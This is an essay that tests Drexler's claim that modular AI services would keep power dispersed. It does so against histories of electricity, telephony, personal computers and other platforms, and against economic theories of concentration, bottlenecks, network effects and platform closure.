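# Modular technologies that came under concentrated control, as precedents for AI services

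## The claim that modular AI services would keep power dispersed

Electricity, telephony, the personal computer, cloud computing and the commercial web all started out dispersed in some way. Many firms supplied the service, different firms could make the parts, or anyone could build to the technical rules. In each, a few firms later gained control of something everyone else needed, such as the telephone wires or the operating system.

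AI may reach most of its users as many separate services, such as one to translate, another to check contracts and another to write code, instead of as one system that does everything. Some people expect this arrangement to keep power over AI in many hands. The older technologies can help test that expectation, because an observer could have said much the same of them at the start.

### What Drexler proposed

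The best-known account of AI as services is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler started from what AI developers already do. They carry out research and development, and the resulting systems perform tasks for clients. He calls these tasks services, and they include translating a page, steering a car and searching for a better neural-network design. He was arguing against a picture then common in AI safety, in which somebody builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single agent with goals of its own, and it improves itself until it outclasses everything else.

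The argument depends mostly on the last example. AI research is made up of human tasks, so if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will automate AI research too. AI progress will then speed up AI progress without any system having to modify itself. Drexler calls the end point Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, a pool of services that can do nearly any task, including developing new services on demand. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. The pool as a whole is general, so no single service needs to be.

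Drexler borrows the internal structure of such a pool from software engineering. Programmers split a large system into parts, define what each part does and how other parts may call on it, and leave the inner workings to whoever builds the part. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, already contains separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler describes this as current practice, expects complex services to remain "neither atomized nor monolithic", and recommends keeping them that way for safety. Developers can test a part on its own, limit the information it receives, and have one system attack or criticize another's proposals, though this last check works only if the critic is independent of the system it criticizes.

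### From many services to many owners

Building AI as modular services doesn't determine who owns them. One company can run ten thousand services, and large software firms routinely divide their own products into parts the way Drexler describes. Even the independence he wants between AI systems comes from differences in tasks, training and data, which a single owner could in principle supply.

Some passages can be read more hopefully. Drexler expected capacity for AI research to be spread widely, and found it hard to imagine more capability inside any one "box" than in the world outside it. But that comparison is between one AI system and all the others, and it leaves open how many firms own the others.

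Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) explicitly leaves open whether AI development will stay dispersed among firms. AI research was then spread across many independent groups, and Drexler thought it could remain so as it was automated. But he also thought automation would probably make proprietary tools, integrated systems and large corporate resources more valuable. If proprietary tools drove steeply accelerating progress, the gap between competing groups could widen until one leader held the strong capabilities. He concludes that the centralization of organizations, the integration of their tools and the architecture of tasks are "only loosely coupled". He also points out that a developer who pools the experience of every deployed car can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, which he considers a decisive advantage for centralized development. Cloud-computing companies,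 he notes, were already marketing "AI as a service".

To get from many services to many holders of power, one must also assume that separate services will have separate owners and that no owner will hold something the others cannot do without. Drexler does not supply this premise. His own list of risks gives some reason to care whether it holds. He wrote that bounded AI services might have no use for acquiring resources and influence, but that the human organizations employing them would quite naturally pursue both.

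The argument also assumes that the services would stay separate, which Ngo (2019) doubted in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and that if AI services also need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a single system. This objection is stronger now that many services run on a few large models. Ngo also expected services to merge as AI replaced people. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution, the firm has no reason to keep the executive, and the narrow systems consolidate into one that both decides and acts. If Ngo is right, the case for dispersal fails regardless of who owns the services. Older modular technologies cannot settle whether AI services will stay separate, but they can show what happens to control when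 the parts do.

### The basic terms, with a coffee machine

A coffee machine that takes capsules is modular. Different people can design, make and replace the machine and the capsules separately because the two meet at a fixed interface, which is the set of rules by which two parts of a system connect. Here the rules cover the capsule's diameter, its rim and the spot where the needle goes in. In software they might be a protocol or a set of calls that one program can make on another.

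A layer is a set of parts that do the same job. All the capsules on the supermarket shelf form one layer, and the machines that accept them form another. The machine and its capsule format together are a platform, a shared base of components and interfaces on which others, here coffee roasters, build their products.

Suppose that one firm owns the format and charges roasters two cents per capsule. Control is then concentrated, meaning that one firm (or a few) can set the prices, interfaces or terms of access on which the rest of the system depends. Thirty roasters may sell two hundred coffees for this machine and compete hard over taste and price. That competition reduces their margins but not the fee, because they all pay it. If the format's owner raises the fee to five cents, every roaster's costs rise by three cents per capsule, and shoppers can't avoid the increase by switching brands.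 The owner can also change the format and make last year's capsules useless.

The format is a bottleneck, a part that the whole system needs and for which users have no good substitute. The number of coffees on sale does not show whether there is a bottleneck. If the owner made the format an open standard, a specification to which anyone may build on equal terms, the owner would lose most of its power over the roasters, even though the parts would be unchanged and the system just as modular.

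### Three starting conditions

When people say a technology "started out decentralized," they can mean that it had many suppliers, separable parts, or open interfaces. None of these guarantees the others. Ten towns can have ten water companies, but a household can't combine services from several of them. A manufacturer can design a machine with separable parts and make every part itself. An open interface lets rivals connect, but they may never do so.

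The five technologies differed in this respect from the beginning:

- Electricity had many local suppliers, but each typically ran its own generators and wires, and neighbouring systems often differed in voltage or frequency.
- American telephony had many suppliers once Bell's first patents ran out in 1894, but rival networks often did not connect with one another.
- The personal computer had many makers and separable parts, with interfaces that were open in some places and closed in others.
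- Cloud computing had separable parts and a good deal of openly available software, but few large suppliers of the underlying data centres.
- The web had all three, since anyone could run a server, publish a page or write a browser to public protocols.

Early telephony shows that a market can have many suppliers without having open interfaces. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo's *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* reports that Bell's competitors, known as the Independents, had 3.1 million telephones in 1907, against Bell's 3.0 million. Some of the Independents were farmers' cooperatives that wanted cheap service quickly and were willing to deal with Bell. Merchants and bankers backed the more established ones, which hoped to become the new monopolists and fought any regulation that would have forced networks to interconnect.

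Electricity and early telephony were more decentralized than modular. They are useful evidence about what happens to many similar suppliers, but weaker evidence about a system of separate parts that users can combine. The personal computer, the cloud and the web are closer to the AI services Drexler had in mind.

When interfaces were open, it was usually because someone had acted to open them. *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, traces the early internet's openness to public funding, standards bodies and a series of interventions: a 1956 antitrust settlement that opened AT&T's patents, IBM's 1969 decision to unbundle software from hardware, and rules that gave outsiders equal access to telephone lines. On this account, one layer was open partly because governments had constrained the owners of another.

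### Many sellers in one layer, one controller in another

The IBM personal computer is a real-world counterpart to the coffee machine. IBM built it largely from components that anyone could buy, so other manufacturers could make compatible machines. Microsoft owned the operating system, MS-DOS, and licensed it to those manufacturers as readily as to IBM. According to Decherney and colleagues, this licensing eventually made IBM irrelevant in the business it had established. Control moved to the operating system layer and to Microsoft, which made no computers, even as the growing number of computer makers made the market look more competitive each year.

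The breakup of AT&T in 1984 created seven regional companies that sold local telephone service, each in its own territory. A household in Chicago could buy from only one of them, Ameritech. Long-distance carriers competed for that household, but each needed Ameritech's wires to reach it. A national count of seven local companies and several long-distance carriers would miss this dependence on one firm. A useful count covers one layer at a time and includes only the suppliers available to a given customer.

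Brookings divides the AI field into chips, cloud computing, foundation models (the large general models underneath many products), developer tools and distribution channels, and judges that a handful of companies increasingly control these. That could be true even if thousands of competing applications ran on top of them.

### Wu's cycle and its critics

In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that open technologies tend to become closed, a pattern he called "the Cycle" and traced through telephony, broadcasting, film and computing. A new medium arrives amid amateur enthusiasm and utopian hopes. Consumers tire of its poor quality or reliability, and established firms grow anxious about their revenues. A mogul, often with help from the federal government, then takes charge and runs the industry in an orderly way. The medium has its golden age and becomes a closed system,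 until a new invention starts the process again.

Decherney and colleagues, reviewing Wu's book in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, admired its ambition more than its historical accuracy. They examine telephony most closely. Wu writes that AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, bought up the Independents with J.P. Morgan's financial backing, while the antitrust authorities settled for a weak promise, the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913. Yet the Independents still held 45 percent of American telephone lines in 1913, and Bell's purchases of their lines then fell sharply. The buying resumed only in 1917, when the market was close to saturation and many Independents preferred selling out to competing for customers Bell already served. The federal government ran the whole telephone system for a year from August 1918, and the postmaster general, who wanted a single unified service, approved 34 mergers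 of competing systems. Bell regained its monopoly, but its rivals and the government contributed substantially to that outcome.

They also object that Wu's "openness" changes meaning from one episode to the next. In the Independents' day it meant rival networks selling the same local service. At the breakup of AT&T it meant access to a local monopoly for firms that sold something else, such as long-distance calls or telephone equipment. Promoting rival networks tries to end a monopoly, while requiring access leaves it in place and makes the owner share the network. Treating the two as the same is much like confusing having many suppliers with having open interfaces.

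These technologies were not always so open at the start, either. Wu treats the Apple II as an open machine, and it had expansion slots for other firms' hardware, but Apple kept the system software to itself and sued a clone maker in 1982. The Commodore 64, a closed design, sold more than seventeen million units. Attempts to close a system could also fail badly. The merger of AOL, the largest dial-up internet provider, with Time Warner, a cable and film giant, destroyed about $200 billion of shareholder value. Wu attributes that failure to the internet's openness, while his reviewers put more weight on the move from dial-up to broadband, which removed the need for a separate provider like AOL.

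Other theories of industrial life cycles predict different paths. The economist George Stigler thought that a young industry starts out vertically integrated, with single firms owning successive layers, because nobody yet sells the inputs it needs. Specialist suppliers appear as the market grows and disappear when it declines. This is nearly the reverse of Wu's order. American cable television fits Stigler's theory better. In 1990, half of all cable networks and thirteen of the fifteen most watched were vertically integrated. By 2009, only 6 percent of all networks and two of the top fifteen were. The business scholar David Teece's theory is closer to Wu's, though it relies on a different mechanism. He argued that once an industry settles on a standard design, an innovator's profits depend heavily on its bargaining power over the suppliers of complementary parts, so it may sign long contracts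 with them or do their work itself. Empirical tests of the life-cycle theories have given mixed results.

These criticisms weaken the Cycle as a law more than they weaken the individual episodes of consolidation. Wu's four industries could not establish a law anyway, because he chose only industries that consolidated. Both sides of the argument, Wu and the life-cycle theorists, also mostly track vertical integration, but a firm can control a system without it. Microsoft owned the operating system that all the IBM clone makers had to license, without owning the clone makers themselves.

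## Economic theory: how a system of separable parts comes under one firm's control

In *Design Rules* (2000), a study of modularity in the computer industry, Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School made a serious economic argument for expecting modular systems to stay dispersed. They treated an attempt to redesign a part as an option in the financial sense, a right without an obligation. An engineer who tries a new battery can use it if it is better and keep the old one if it is not.

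Suppose a laptop has two parts worth improving, the battery and the screen, and a new design for either is equally likely to make the laptop worth $10 more or $10 less. If the parts are so interdependent that engineers have to redesign them together, they must accept or reject both changes as a whole. A quarter of the time they gain $20, half the time the changes cancel out, and a quarter of the time they reject a $20 loss, so the average gain is $5. If they can replace the parts separately, they can keep every improvement and reject every failure. The average gain is then $5 per part, or $10 in total, which is twice as much from the same experiments.

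More attempts raise the gain further. With three teams working on each separate part, the chance that at least one succeeds is seven in eight, and the two parts together yield $17.50 on average. Three attempts at redesigning the whole laptop yield about $11.60. Greater risk also raises the gains. If each new design could add or subtract $20 instead of $10, all these gains would double, because designers discard the failures, however bad.

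Factories work in nearly the opposite way. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin 2017) shows this with a model of production in steps. If a sewing-machine factory has three steps that can handle 100, 80 and 120 machines a day, it produces 80. Adding another step, or making any step less predictable, can lower the expected output of the whole line but never raise it. Someone therefore has to monitor the whole line and fix whichever step is slowest, and Baldwin argues that this favored vertical integration and managerial hierarchy in the late nineteenth century. Platforms instead benefit from having many options, which outside firms can supply without loss of compatibility. On her account, this is why vertically integrated companies dominated the computer industry in 1980 and had almost disappeared from it by 2000.

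That explains well why many firms came to make computer parts, but it is a weaker argument about control. Three teams inside one company would produce the same $17.50, and in Baldwin's own description of the industry in 2000, the largest firms sponsor open platforms as well as taking part in them. The laptop arithmetic also leaves out the cost of experiments. Hundreds of firms can try to make a better part when a serious attempt is cheap, but very few can when it costs a large share of what the whole market spends.

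### Why a larger market may not support more firms

One would expect a growing market to make room for more suppliers, and in the simplest model it does. Suppose buyers spend a fixed total S on a product, and each firm must pay an unrecoverable cost σ to enter. The firms compete in the manner economists call Cournot competition: each decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take the total. With N identical firms, each makes 1/N of the sales and keeps 1/N of its revenue as margin, so it earns S/N² before paying for entry. Firms keep entering until that sum just covers σ, which gives

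N = √(S/σ).

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, credit the economist John Sutton with a formula in which the number of firms a market supports equals the square root of the ratio of market size to entry cost. A market 100 times the entry cost supports 10 firms, and a market 10,000 times the entry cost supports 100. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market, but it has no ceiling.

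The result changes when firms can also spend money to make their product better. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A firm cannot recover the money, but it chooses how much to spend, and it has a reason to spend more whenever there are more customers to win. Sutton's main examples are advertising and research. *İçsel Batık Maliyetler ve Piyasa Yapısı* (Arvas 2014), a Turkish-language account of the theory, describes it as a three-stage game. Firms decide whether to enter, then choose how good to make their product, then compete as before. They all stay at the minimum quality until the market passes a threshold size, when they start trying to outspend one another.

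How far they go depends on how quickly quality becomes expensive. Let the cost of quality rise with quality to the power γ, so that a 1 percent improvement raises a firm's quality spending by about γ percent. In a very large market the original entry fee hardly matters, and two conditions fix the number of firms. First, a firm's spending F must equal what it earns, so F = S/N². Second, each firm improves its product until the next small improvement costs as much as it brings in, which in Sutton's model means γF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³. Substituting the first condition into the second gives

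N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2.

The size of the market, S, no longer appears in the equation. The solution is about 2.6 firms for γ = 2 and about 3.7 for γ = 4. Rounded down to whole firms, that is two and three respectively, in a market of any size above the range where entry costs matter.

Growth in the market doesn't make room for a third firm. Suppose buyers spend $1 billion a year and γ is 2. With two firms, each earns $250 million before fixed costs and spends $125 million on quality. If a third firm joined and all three competed in the same way, each would earn $111 million before fixed costs but spend $148 million on quality, so the third firm stays out. If the market grew to $10 billion, all these figures would rise tenfold, including the loss, and the third firm would still stay out.

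Spending has this effect only if customers respond to it. In a simpler version that Richard Schmalensee published in 1992, firms compete through advertising at a fixed price, and a parameter measures how strongly market shares respond to advertising. When the parameter is 1 or less, the number of firms the market supports keeps rising as it grows. At 1.5, the market never supports more than three firms. A layer should therefore fragment as it grows if buyers barely notice differences in quality or if spending does little to improve quality.

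In a modular system, this calculation applies to each layer separately. If the coffee roasters in the earlier example face low entry costs and modest returns to research, there could be hundreds of them. But if the coffee machine is expensive to develop and drinkers strongly prefer the best one, only two or three machine makers may survive. Dividing the product into parts would not prevent this. The cost of training large AI models is an obvious candidate for the kind of development spending that leaves a layer with only a few firms.

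### How much weight Sutton's result can bear

The result comes from a particular game-theoretic model, and small changes in a game's specification can change its results, as Stewart observes in *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*, a review of Sutton's book. Sutton responded by keeping only predictions that hold across many specifications. The main one is that concentration will not fall below a certain floor as the market grows. Martin (2009), in *Microfoundations for the Linear Demand Product Differentiation Model, with Applications*, described demand differently and found something similar, that the number of product varieties did not depend on the number of consumers. The exact figures of 2.6 and 3.7 deserve much less trust than the existence of the floor.

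Sutton also tested the idea on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, combining statistics with histories of each industry. Studies of supermarkets found the same floor on concentration, which stayed well above zero however large the market. These are all consumer industries, and most lack the technical interfaces that matter in computing. In a later survey, *Market Structure* (2007), Sutton presents the approach as a way to explain why some industries are more concentrated than others. It doesn't predict which firm will lead an industry or for how long.

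Concentration may also be good for buyers. Ford and Stern simulated Sutton's model and measured consumers' welfare by the ratio of quality to price. After the market passed the threshold size, the number of firms slowly fell and prices rose, but quality rose by more, so consumers were better off. This measure leaves out any power the surviving firms gain over the suppliers and developers who depend on them.

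Other economists doubted that having few firms implied much power over prices. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in 1982 that even a monopolist must charge an efficient price if a rival could enter at once, undercut it and leave again without losing money. American airline deregulation in the late 1970s seemed a good test, since an airline can move its aircraft to another route. After an unsettled start, though, the established carriers kept the best take-off and landing slots, came to dominate hub airports and kept entrants out of them. The argument has even less force where costs are sunk, because a firm that has spent $125 million on research, for example, can't recover the money when it leaves.

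### Few platforms, with several firms on each

Sutton counted firms, but Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein argued in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999) that in computing one should count platforms first. Customers and software companies sink money into a platform, as does the firm that sponsors it. Customers train their staff and convert their data, and software companies write programs that run nowhere else. These investments are hard to duplicate, so each segment of the industry tends to have few platforms, even when demand is large.

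A platform's key components can come from several firms, however, none of which can advance the platform alone. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this divided technical leadership. If a market has room for two platforms, and five firms supply essential components to each, then ten firms matter and perhaps none of them controls either platform. A processor maker that wants a faster machine, for instance, may need the cooperation of the operating system's developer, which in turn needs the computer manufacturers.

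All the partners want the platform to sell, but each also wants the other components to be cheap and plentiful, because customers then have more left to spend on its own component. So each has a reason to help new suppliers enter its partners' layers and to keep them out of its own.

Divided leadership ends when one partner can bring customers to the next version of the platform without the others. That partner might start making the others' components itself, or find enough alternative suppliers that no single supplier can block the new version. It might also control an interface that everyone has to follow, and change it on its own schedule. IBM lost control of the PC platform partly in this way, without customers having to abandon the platform, because other manufacturers could replace IBM's contribution but nobody could readily replace Microsoft's.

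The theory also allows for a firm to lose control. Established computer platforms were very hard to challenge directly, but a newcomer could start with customers they served badly. Minicomputers and personal computers both began in uses that mainframe makers cared little about, and improved until they could take over some of the mainframe's work. A platform's hold on its own users therefore gives it only limited protection against a platform developed for other uses.

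Divided technical leadership is hard to identify while it lasts. Observers can tell whether one partner could advance the platform without the others only when it tries, and partners seldom try while they are all making money. Three cooperating firms may therefore appear to have a balance of power when one of them could already do without the other two.

### Technical and strategic bottlenecks

Baldwin's work on bottlenecks explains how such a firm might reach that position. In *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities* (2014), she distinguished a technical bottleneck from a strategic one. A technical bottleneck is a part whose shortcomings limit the performance of the whole system. In the sewing-machine works, it was the step that could handle only 80 machines a day. In a computer, it might be memory so slow that the processor is idle half the time.

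A technical bottleneck gives a firm power only if the firm has a unique solution and can control who uses it, for example by patenting the design or keeping it secret. It is then a strategic bottleneck. If a firm solves a memory problem that slows computers down but anyone can copy the solution, computers get faster and the firm gains little. If three firms hold patents on three equally good solutions, computer makers can make the firms compete for their business.

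Modularity can make a strategic bottleneck cheaper to hold. In an integrated system, a firm that wants the critical part may have to build everything around it. Once fixed interfaces separate the parts, the firm can keep that one part and leave the rest to others. Baldwin and Clark had earlier described this strategy as keeping a small "footprint". Their main example was Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker that bought mostly standard components and concentrated on a few pieces that determined performance. Sun overtook Apollo, a competitor that designed more of the machine itself. A company can therefore have great influence over a system while owning a small fraction of it, and standard measures of company size will not reflect that influence.

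Bottlenecks also move. Once a firm solves the memory problem, the processor may become the limit, and then the network connection. If a different firm solves each bottleneck, none stays in control for long. To keep control, a firm has to solve each new bottleneck itself, buy the firm that did, or control a part that remains necessary wherever the bottleneck is. The most useful part to control is the interface between the others, because improvements elsewhere usually have to work through it.

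### Network effects and switching costs

Network effects can also give a firm control, even if it has neither outspent its rivals nor found the best solution to a technical problem. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. Suppose each person you can reach on a messaging service is worth 10 cents a month to you. Two hundred of your contacts use the leading service and twenty use its rival. The rival would have to be $18 a month cheaper, or better by the same amount, before you would switch on your own. Everyone might prefer the rival if they all switched together, but each person has good reason to wait for the others.

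The effect can also work through complementary products. Software companies write first for the operating system with the most users, and the larger choice of software then attracts more users. A small early lead may grow until one product has nearly the whole market, even if the losing product was as good. The strength of this tendency depends on whom people want to reach. Someone who exchanges messages with the same six relatives needs only those six on the service, so a small network can survive among people who mostly talk to each other.

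Interconnection links rival networks so that the customers of one can reach those of another. It removes the $18 gap because the rival's users can then reach the same 220 people. Multihoming, or using several competing suppliers at once, reduces the gap by letting people join the smaller service without leaving the larger one. The network effect still exists in both cases, but it no longer benefits only one firm.

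Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier. Unlike network effects, they would exist even if there were only one customer. If moving a company's records to a new accounting program takes $1,200 of staff time, and the company expects to use the new program for four years, its present supplier can charge $25 a month more than an equally good competitor before moving becomes worthwhile. The competitor's number of users doesn't affect this calculation. With messaging apps, by contrast, people can often install another one in a minute at no charge, but it is no use to them if nobody they want to talk to is on it.

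Network effects tend to reduce the number of firms, because customers want to be where the others are. Switching costs can leave ten suppliers in business, each with its own captive customers. Those suppliers will compete fiercely for new customers, perhaps at a loss, and recover the money once those customers are locked in. Such a market can look dispersed even though every established customer faces something close to a monopoly. Making records easy to export would help customers who want to change accounting software, but it would do little for someone whose friends are all on another social network.

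### When a platform owner gains by closing

All these routes can leave one firm in charge of a platform that many others make products for, and that firm has to decide whether to let them. Farrell and Weiser (2002; final version 2003) examined this choice in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, written during a debate over whether American cable and telephone companies should have to open their broadband lines to independent internet providers. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wanted regulators to require it. Chicago School economists, who were generally sceptical of such rules, expected companies to provide access wherever it was efficient.

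The Chicago argument, which Farrell and Weiser call ICE (internalizing complementary efficiencies), is that even a monopolist wants good complements, meaning products that people use together with its own. Suppose a household will make 1,000 cups with the coffee machine. The firm that sells the machine has a coffee that costs 20 cents a cup to make and is worth 50 cents to the household. By excluding all other coffees, the firm can earn at most $300. Outside roasters could make a coffee worth 60 cents at the same cost. If the firm lets them in and competition brings their price down to 20 cents, the household gains 40 cents a cup, or $400 in all. The firm can then add up to $400 to the price of the machine, so it can earn $100 more by opening the format than by excluding other coffees.

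Given this result, we should be cautious about assuming that monopolists always shut others out. But an owner that follows ICE perfectly still has complete control of the platform, even though the market in complements is open. The household can now choose among coffees and the roasters have customers, while the owner collects $400 instead of $300. The owner also still sets the terms, and it can change them once the roasters have bought their equipment.

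Farrell and Weiser find ICE often persuasive but give eight exceptions in which a monopolist may close its platform even though opening it would be more efficient. Price regulation is the easiest to see in the coffee example. If a regulator holds the machine's price down to its cost, the owner can no longer collect the $400, but it can still collect $300 by closing the format and selling its own capsules at 50 cents. This exception is called Baxter's law, after William Baxter, the antitrust official who brought about the breakup of AT&T. Each of the eight exceptions implies a different setting in which to expect closed platforms.

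| Exception | Why the owner might close the platform | Where one would expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter's law | Regulation stops the owner from profiting on the platform, so it takes the profit on complements | A price cap on the platform but none on the complements |
| Price discrimination | Sales of complements let the owner charge heavy users more | Large differences in use between customers |
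| Potential competition | An independent complement could become a rival platform, or help one to enter | Complements that run on several platforms or could replace part of this one |
| Bargaining problems | The owner and outsiders can't agree on how to share the gain, or don't trust each other to keep an agreement | Outsiders who must invest heavily before the terms are certain |
| Incompetent incumbents | The owner misjudges its own interest | Closure that loses money, particularly at firms with an older business to protect |
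| Option value | The owner captures only part of the value of outsiders' experiments | New technologies whose best uses nobody knows yet |
| Regulatory strategy | Voluntary access could encourage a regulator to demand more | Pending disputes over access rules |
| Incomplete complementarity | Shutting rivals out weakens them among customers who don't use the platform | Complements with substantial sales elsewhere |

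The option-value exception returns to Baldwin and Clark's argument that modularity makes experiments by many outsiders valuable to the system as a whole, but its conclusion is less favourable. The machine's owner receives only part of that value, so it may admit too few experimenters. For example, if the best roaster's coffee is worth 70 cents and the next best 60, the best roaster can keep much of the 10-cent difference.

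A closed platform is still weak evidence that any of the exceptions applies. Farrell and Weiser stress that close integration has advantages, and an owner may close its platform simply because the parts work better when one firm designs them together. But they also offer eight reasons why a monopolist might close a platform inefficiently, and say they know of no comparable set of reasons for opening one inefficiently. If they are right, monopoly platforms will more often be too closed than too open.

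It is easy to fit the theory to any history once the outcome is known, because ICE can explain an open platform, and efficiency or one of the eight exceptions can explain a closed one. A fair test would identify the condition for an exception before the outcome is known, then check whether the owner's behavior depends on it. If an owner closed its platform because of a price cap, it should become more willing to open it when the regulator removes the cap. If it closed the platform because it feared a future competitor, it should obstruct products that also run on other platforms and tolerate equally successful ones that run only on its own.

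## Electricity: from local plants to holding companies

Around 1890, Americans who wanted electric light could run a generator in the basement or buy current from a small plant a few blocks away. The model for such plants was the Pearl Street station in New York, which Thomas Edison opened in 1882. It had 59 customers, who paid about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. By the end of the 1880s, many cities had small central stations. Factories, hotels and apartment buildings often preferred to run their own "isolated" plants, and some sold spare current to their neighbors.

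In 1907, a private company that sold electricity to a whole city from a few large plants was still one arrangement among several. A 1999 draft paper by the sociologists McGuire and Granovetter, *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure*, reports that isolated and neighborhood plants supplied 50 percent of the country's electricity in 1889 and 58.5 percent in 1907. It also gives the railways' share as 47.4 percent in 1902, so the categories must overlap or the percentages refer to different totals. Publicly owned and other not-for-profit utilities, most of them municipal, had 27 percent of the plants serving the public in 1907 but only 8 percent of the sales.

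By 1932 that arrangement dominated the industry, and a few holding companies controlled most of it.

### Why large systems became cheaper

The early stations used direct current at low voltage, which could not travel far. The power a wire carries is the voltage times the current, but the power it loses as heat is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Suppose a station delivers 10 kilowatts at 100 volts through wires with a resistance of 0.1 ohm. The current is 100 amperes, so the loss is 100² × 0.1 watts, or 1 kilowatt. If the customer is ten times as far away, the resistance is 1 ohm and the wires lose 10 kilowatts to deliver 10. At 1,000 volts the same power needs only 10 amperes, and the loss over the longer distance is 0.1 kilowatts.

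But 1,000 volts is too high for a lamp. With alternating current, a transformer could raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. Engineers had no cheap way to do this with direct current. In 1896, George Westinghouse's hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls used alternating current to send power more than 20 miles to Buffalo.

A station that could reach more customers could use a bigger machine, and steam turbines soon made big machines much more efficient. The average American heat rate, the fuel energy a plant uses to produce one kilowatt-hour, fell from 92,500 British thermal units (Btu) in 1902 to 20,700 in 1932. Since a kilowatt-hour is equivalent to 3,412 Btu, the average plant's efficiency rose from less than 4 percent to more than 16 percent, which a basement generator could not match.

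High-voltage lines also connected towns to one another, so that a town could close its own plant and buy from a larger one elsewhere. This brought in a further saving, called load diversity, which doesn't depend on better machines at all. A plant has to be large enough for its busiest hour, but different customers are busy at different hours. Here is the demand, in kilowatts, of three imaginary customers:

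| | 4 a.m. | 11 a.m. | 8 p.m. | Plant needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 60 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Factory | 10 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Apartment building | 10 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 140 | 110 | 240 |

If each customer builds a plant, they need 240 kilowatts of equipment in total, whereas one shared plant needs 140. Without new equipment, the shared plant could also supply an ice maker that uses 60 kilowatts at 4 a.m. and none at other times, so the plant's owner would gain even by charging the ice maker little more than the cost of fuel. A second factory with the same hours as the first, however, would add 100 kilowatts to the 11 a.m. peak, as much as it would need in a plant of its own. A system therefore gains from load diversity when it connects customers who use power at different times, but new customers add less to that gain once the system has a good mixture.

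Customers received at least some of these savings. The average residential price, not adjusted for inflation, fell from about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at the start of the century to 5.6 cents in 1932.

All this makes a good case that electricity within one area was a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Two companies on the same street would each need their own wires, and each would get only part of the load diversity. But this argument applies only to customers whom wires can connect, so it gives no reason for one company to own utilities a thousand miles apart.

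### Insull and the regulated monopoly

Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary, became president of Chicago Edison in 1892, when it was one of many electric companies in the city. He bought its main competitor, Chicago Arc Light and Power, the following year. Later in the decade he acquired Commonwealth Electric, which held a long franchise from the city. In 1907 he merged it with Chicago Edison to form Commonwealth Edison.

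Insull's other rivals were potential customers who generated their own electricity, and he competed with them on price. By the mid-1890s he charged each customer separately for the capacity it might need and the electricity it used, with the rate for electricity falling as use rose. This attracted the large daytime users that a lighting company lacked. Industry's share of his load rose from 25 percent in 1895 to 50 percent in 1899, and the extra sales justified new machines that cut his coal use per kilowatt-hour by 80 percent between 1896 and 1903. According to McGuire and Granovetter, his rate fell from 20 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897 and 2.5 cents in 1909, although bulk sales probably lowered the last figure.

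Municipal ownership was harder to undercut. From 1895, hundreds of cities and towns considered setting up their own systems, and more than 230 did so. In 1898 Insull, then president of both of the industry's trade associations, asked its annual convention to support state regulation. He wanted long franchises, recognition of each utility as a natural monopoly, a guaranteed return for investors and compensation if a government revoked a franchise. In exchange, the utilities would accept state control of their prices.

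Many of his colleagues were unconvinced, and in 1905 only Massachusetts had a commission, with only advisory powers. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up commissions in 1907, and more than 20 other states soon followed. State protection of a utility's territory kept out competitors, which reduced the risk to its lenders. This mattered a great deal because a utility had to raise most of its money before it could sell anything. Hausman (2004), in *Personal and Financial Networks in the US Electric Utility Industry*, compared the capital needed per unit of output across industries and found that, before the First World War, only the steam railways in their early years had come close to electric power.

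### How holding companies stacked control

A holding company owns enough shares in other companies to control them. In *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance*, Pérez-González (2014) gives several reasons why electric utilities came under the control of such companies. Engineering skill and capital were scarce, and firms that had them could use them in many towns. Because local and state franchises differed, buying control of a utility was also easier than merging with it. In the 1920s, high-voltage lines made larger regional systems worthwhile, and a booming stock market supplied the money. The number of generating companies fell from about 4,300 to about 1,600 during the decade.

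A holding company needed little money to control a utility. For example, an electric company might have $100 million of power plants, paid for with $60 million of bonds, $20 million of non-voting shares and $20 million of voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying slightly more than half the voting shares, for about $10 million. If the holding company raises that money in the same proportions, only $2 million of it comes from voting shares, so a second holding company can control the first for about $1 million. If the second company is financed the same way, someone with just over $100,000 of its voting shares controls the $100 million of power plants. Some real utilities had more than ten layers of companies above them.

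The same structure multiplied losses. If the plant in this example loses 10 percent of its value, the voting shares lose half of theirs, because the bondholders and non-voting shareholders have first claim on what is left. The first holding company's $10 million stake falls to $5 million, less than the $6 million it owes on its bonds. Falling demand in the Depression bankrupted several highly indebted groups, including Insull's Middle West Utilities.

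Holding companies could also evade the regulation that Insull had asked for. A state commission typically let a utility recover its costs from customers, including what it paid its parent company for engineering work, equipment and loans. The parent could overcharge its subsidiary and take the profit in another state, where the commission had no authority. This is close to what Farrell and Weiser call Baxter's law, in which a firm with a price cap on one product takes its profit on another. Here customers paid for both products through the same electricity bill.

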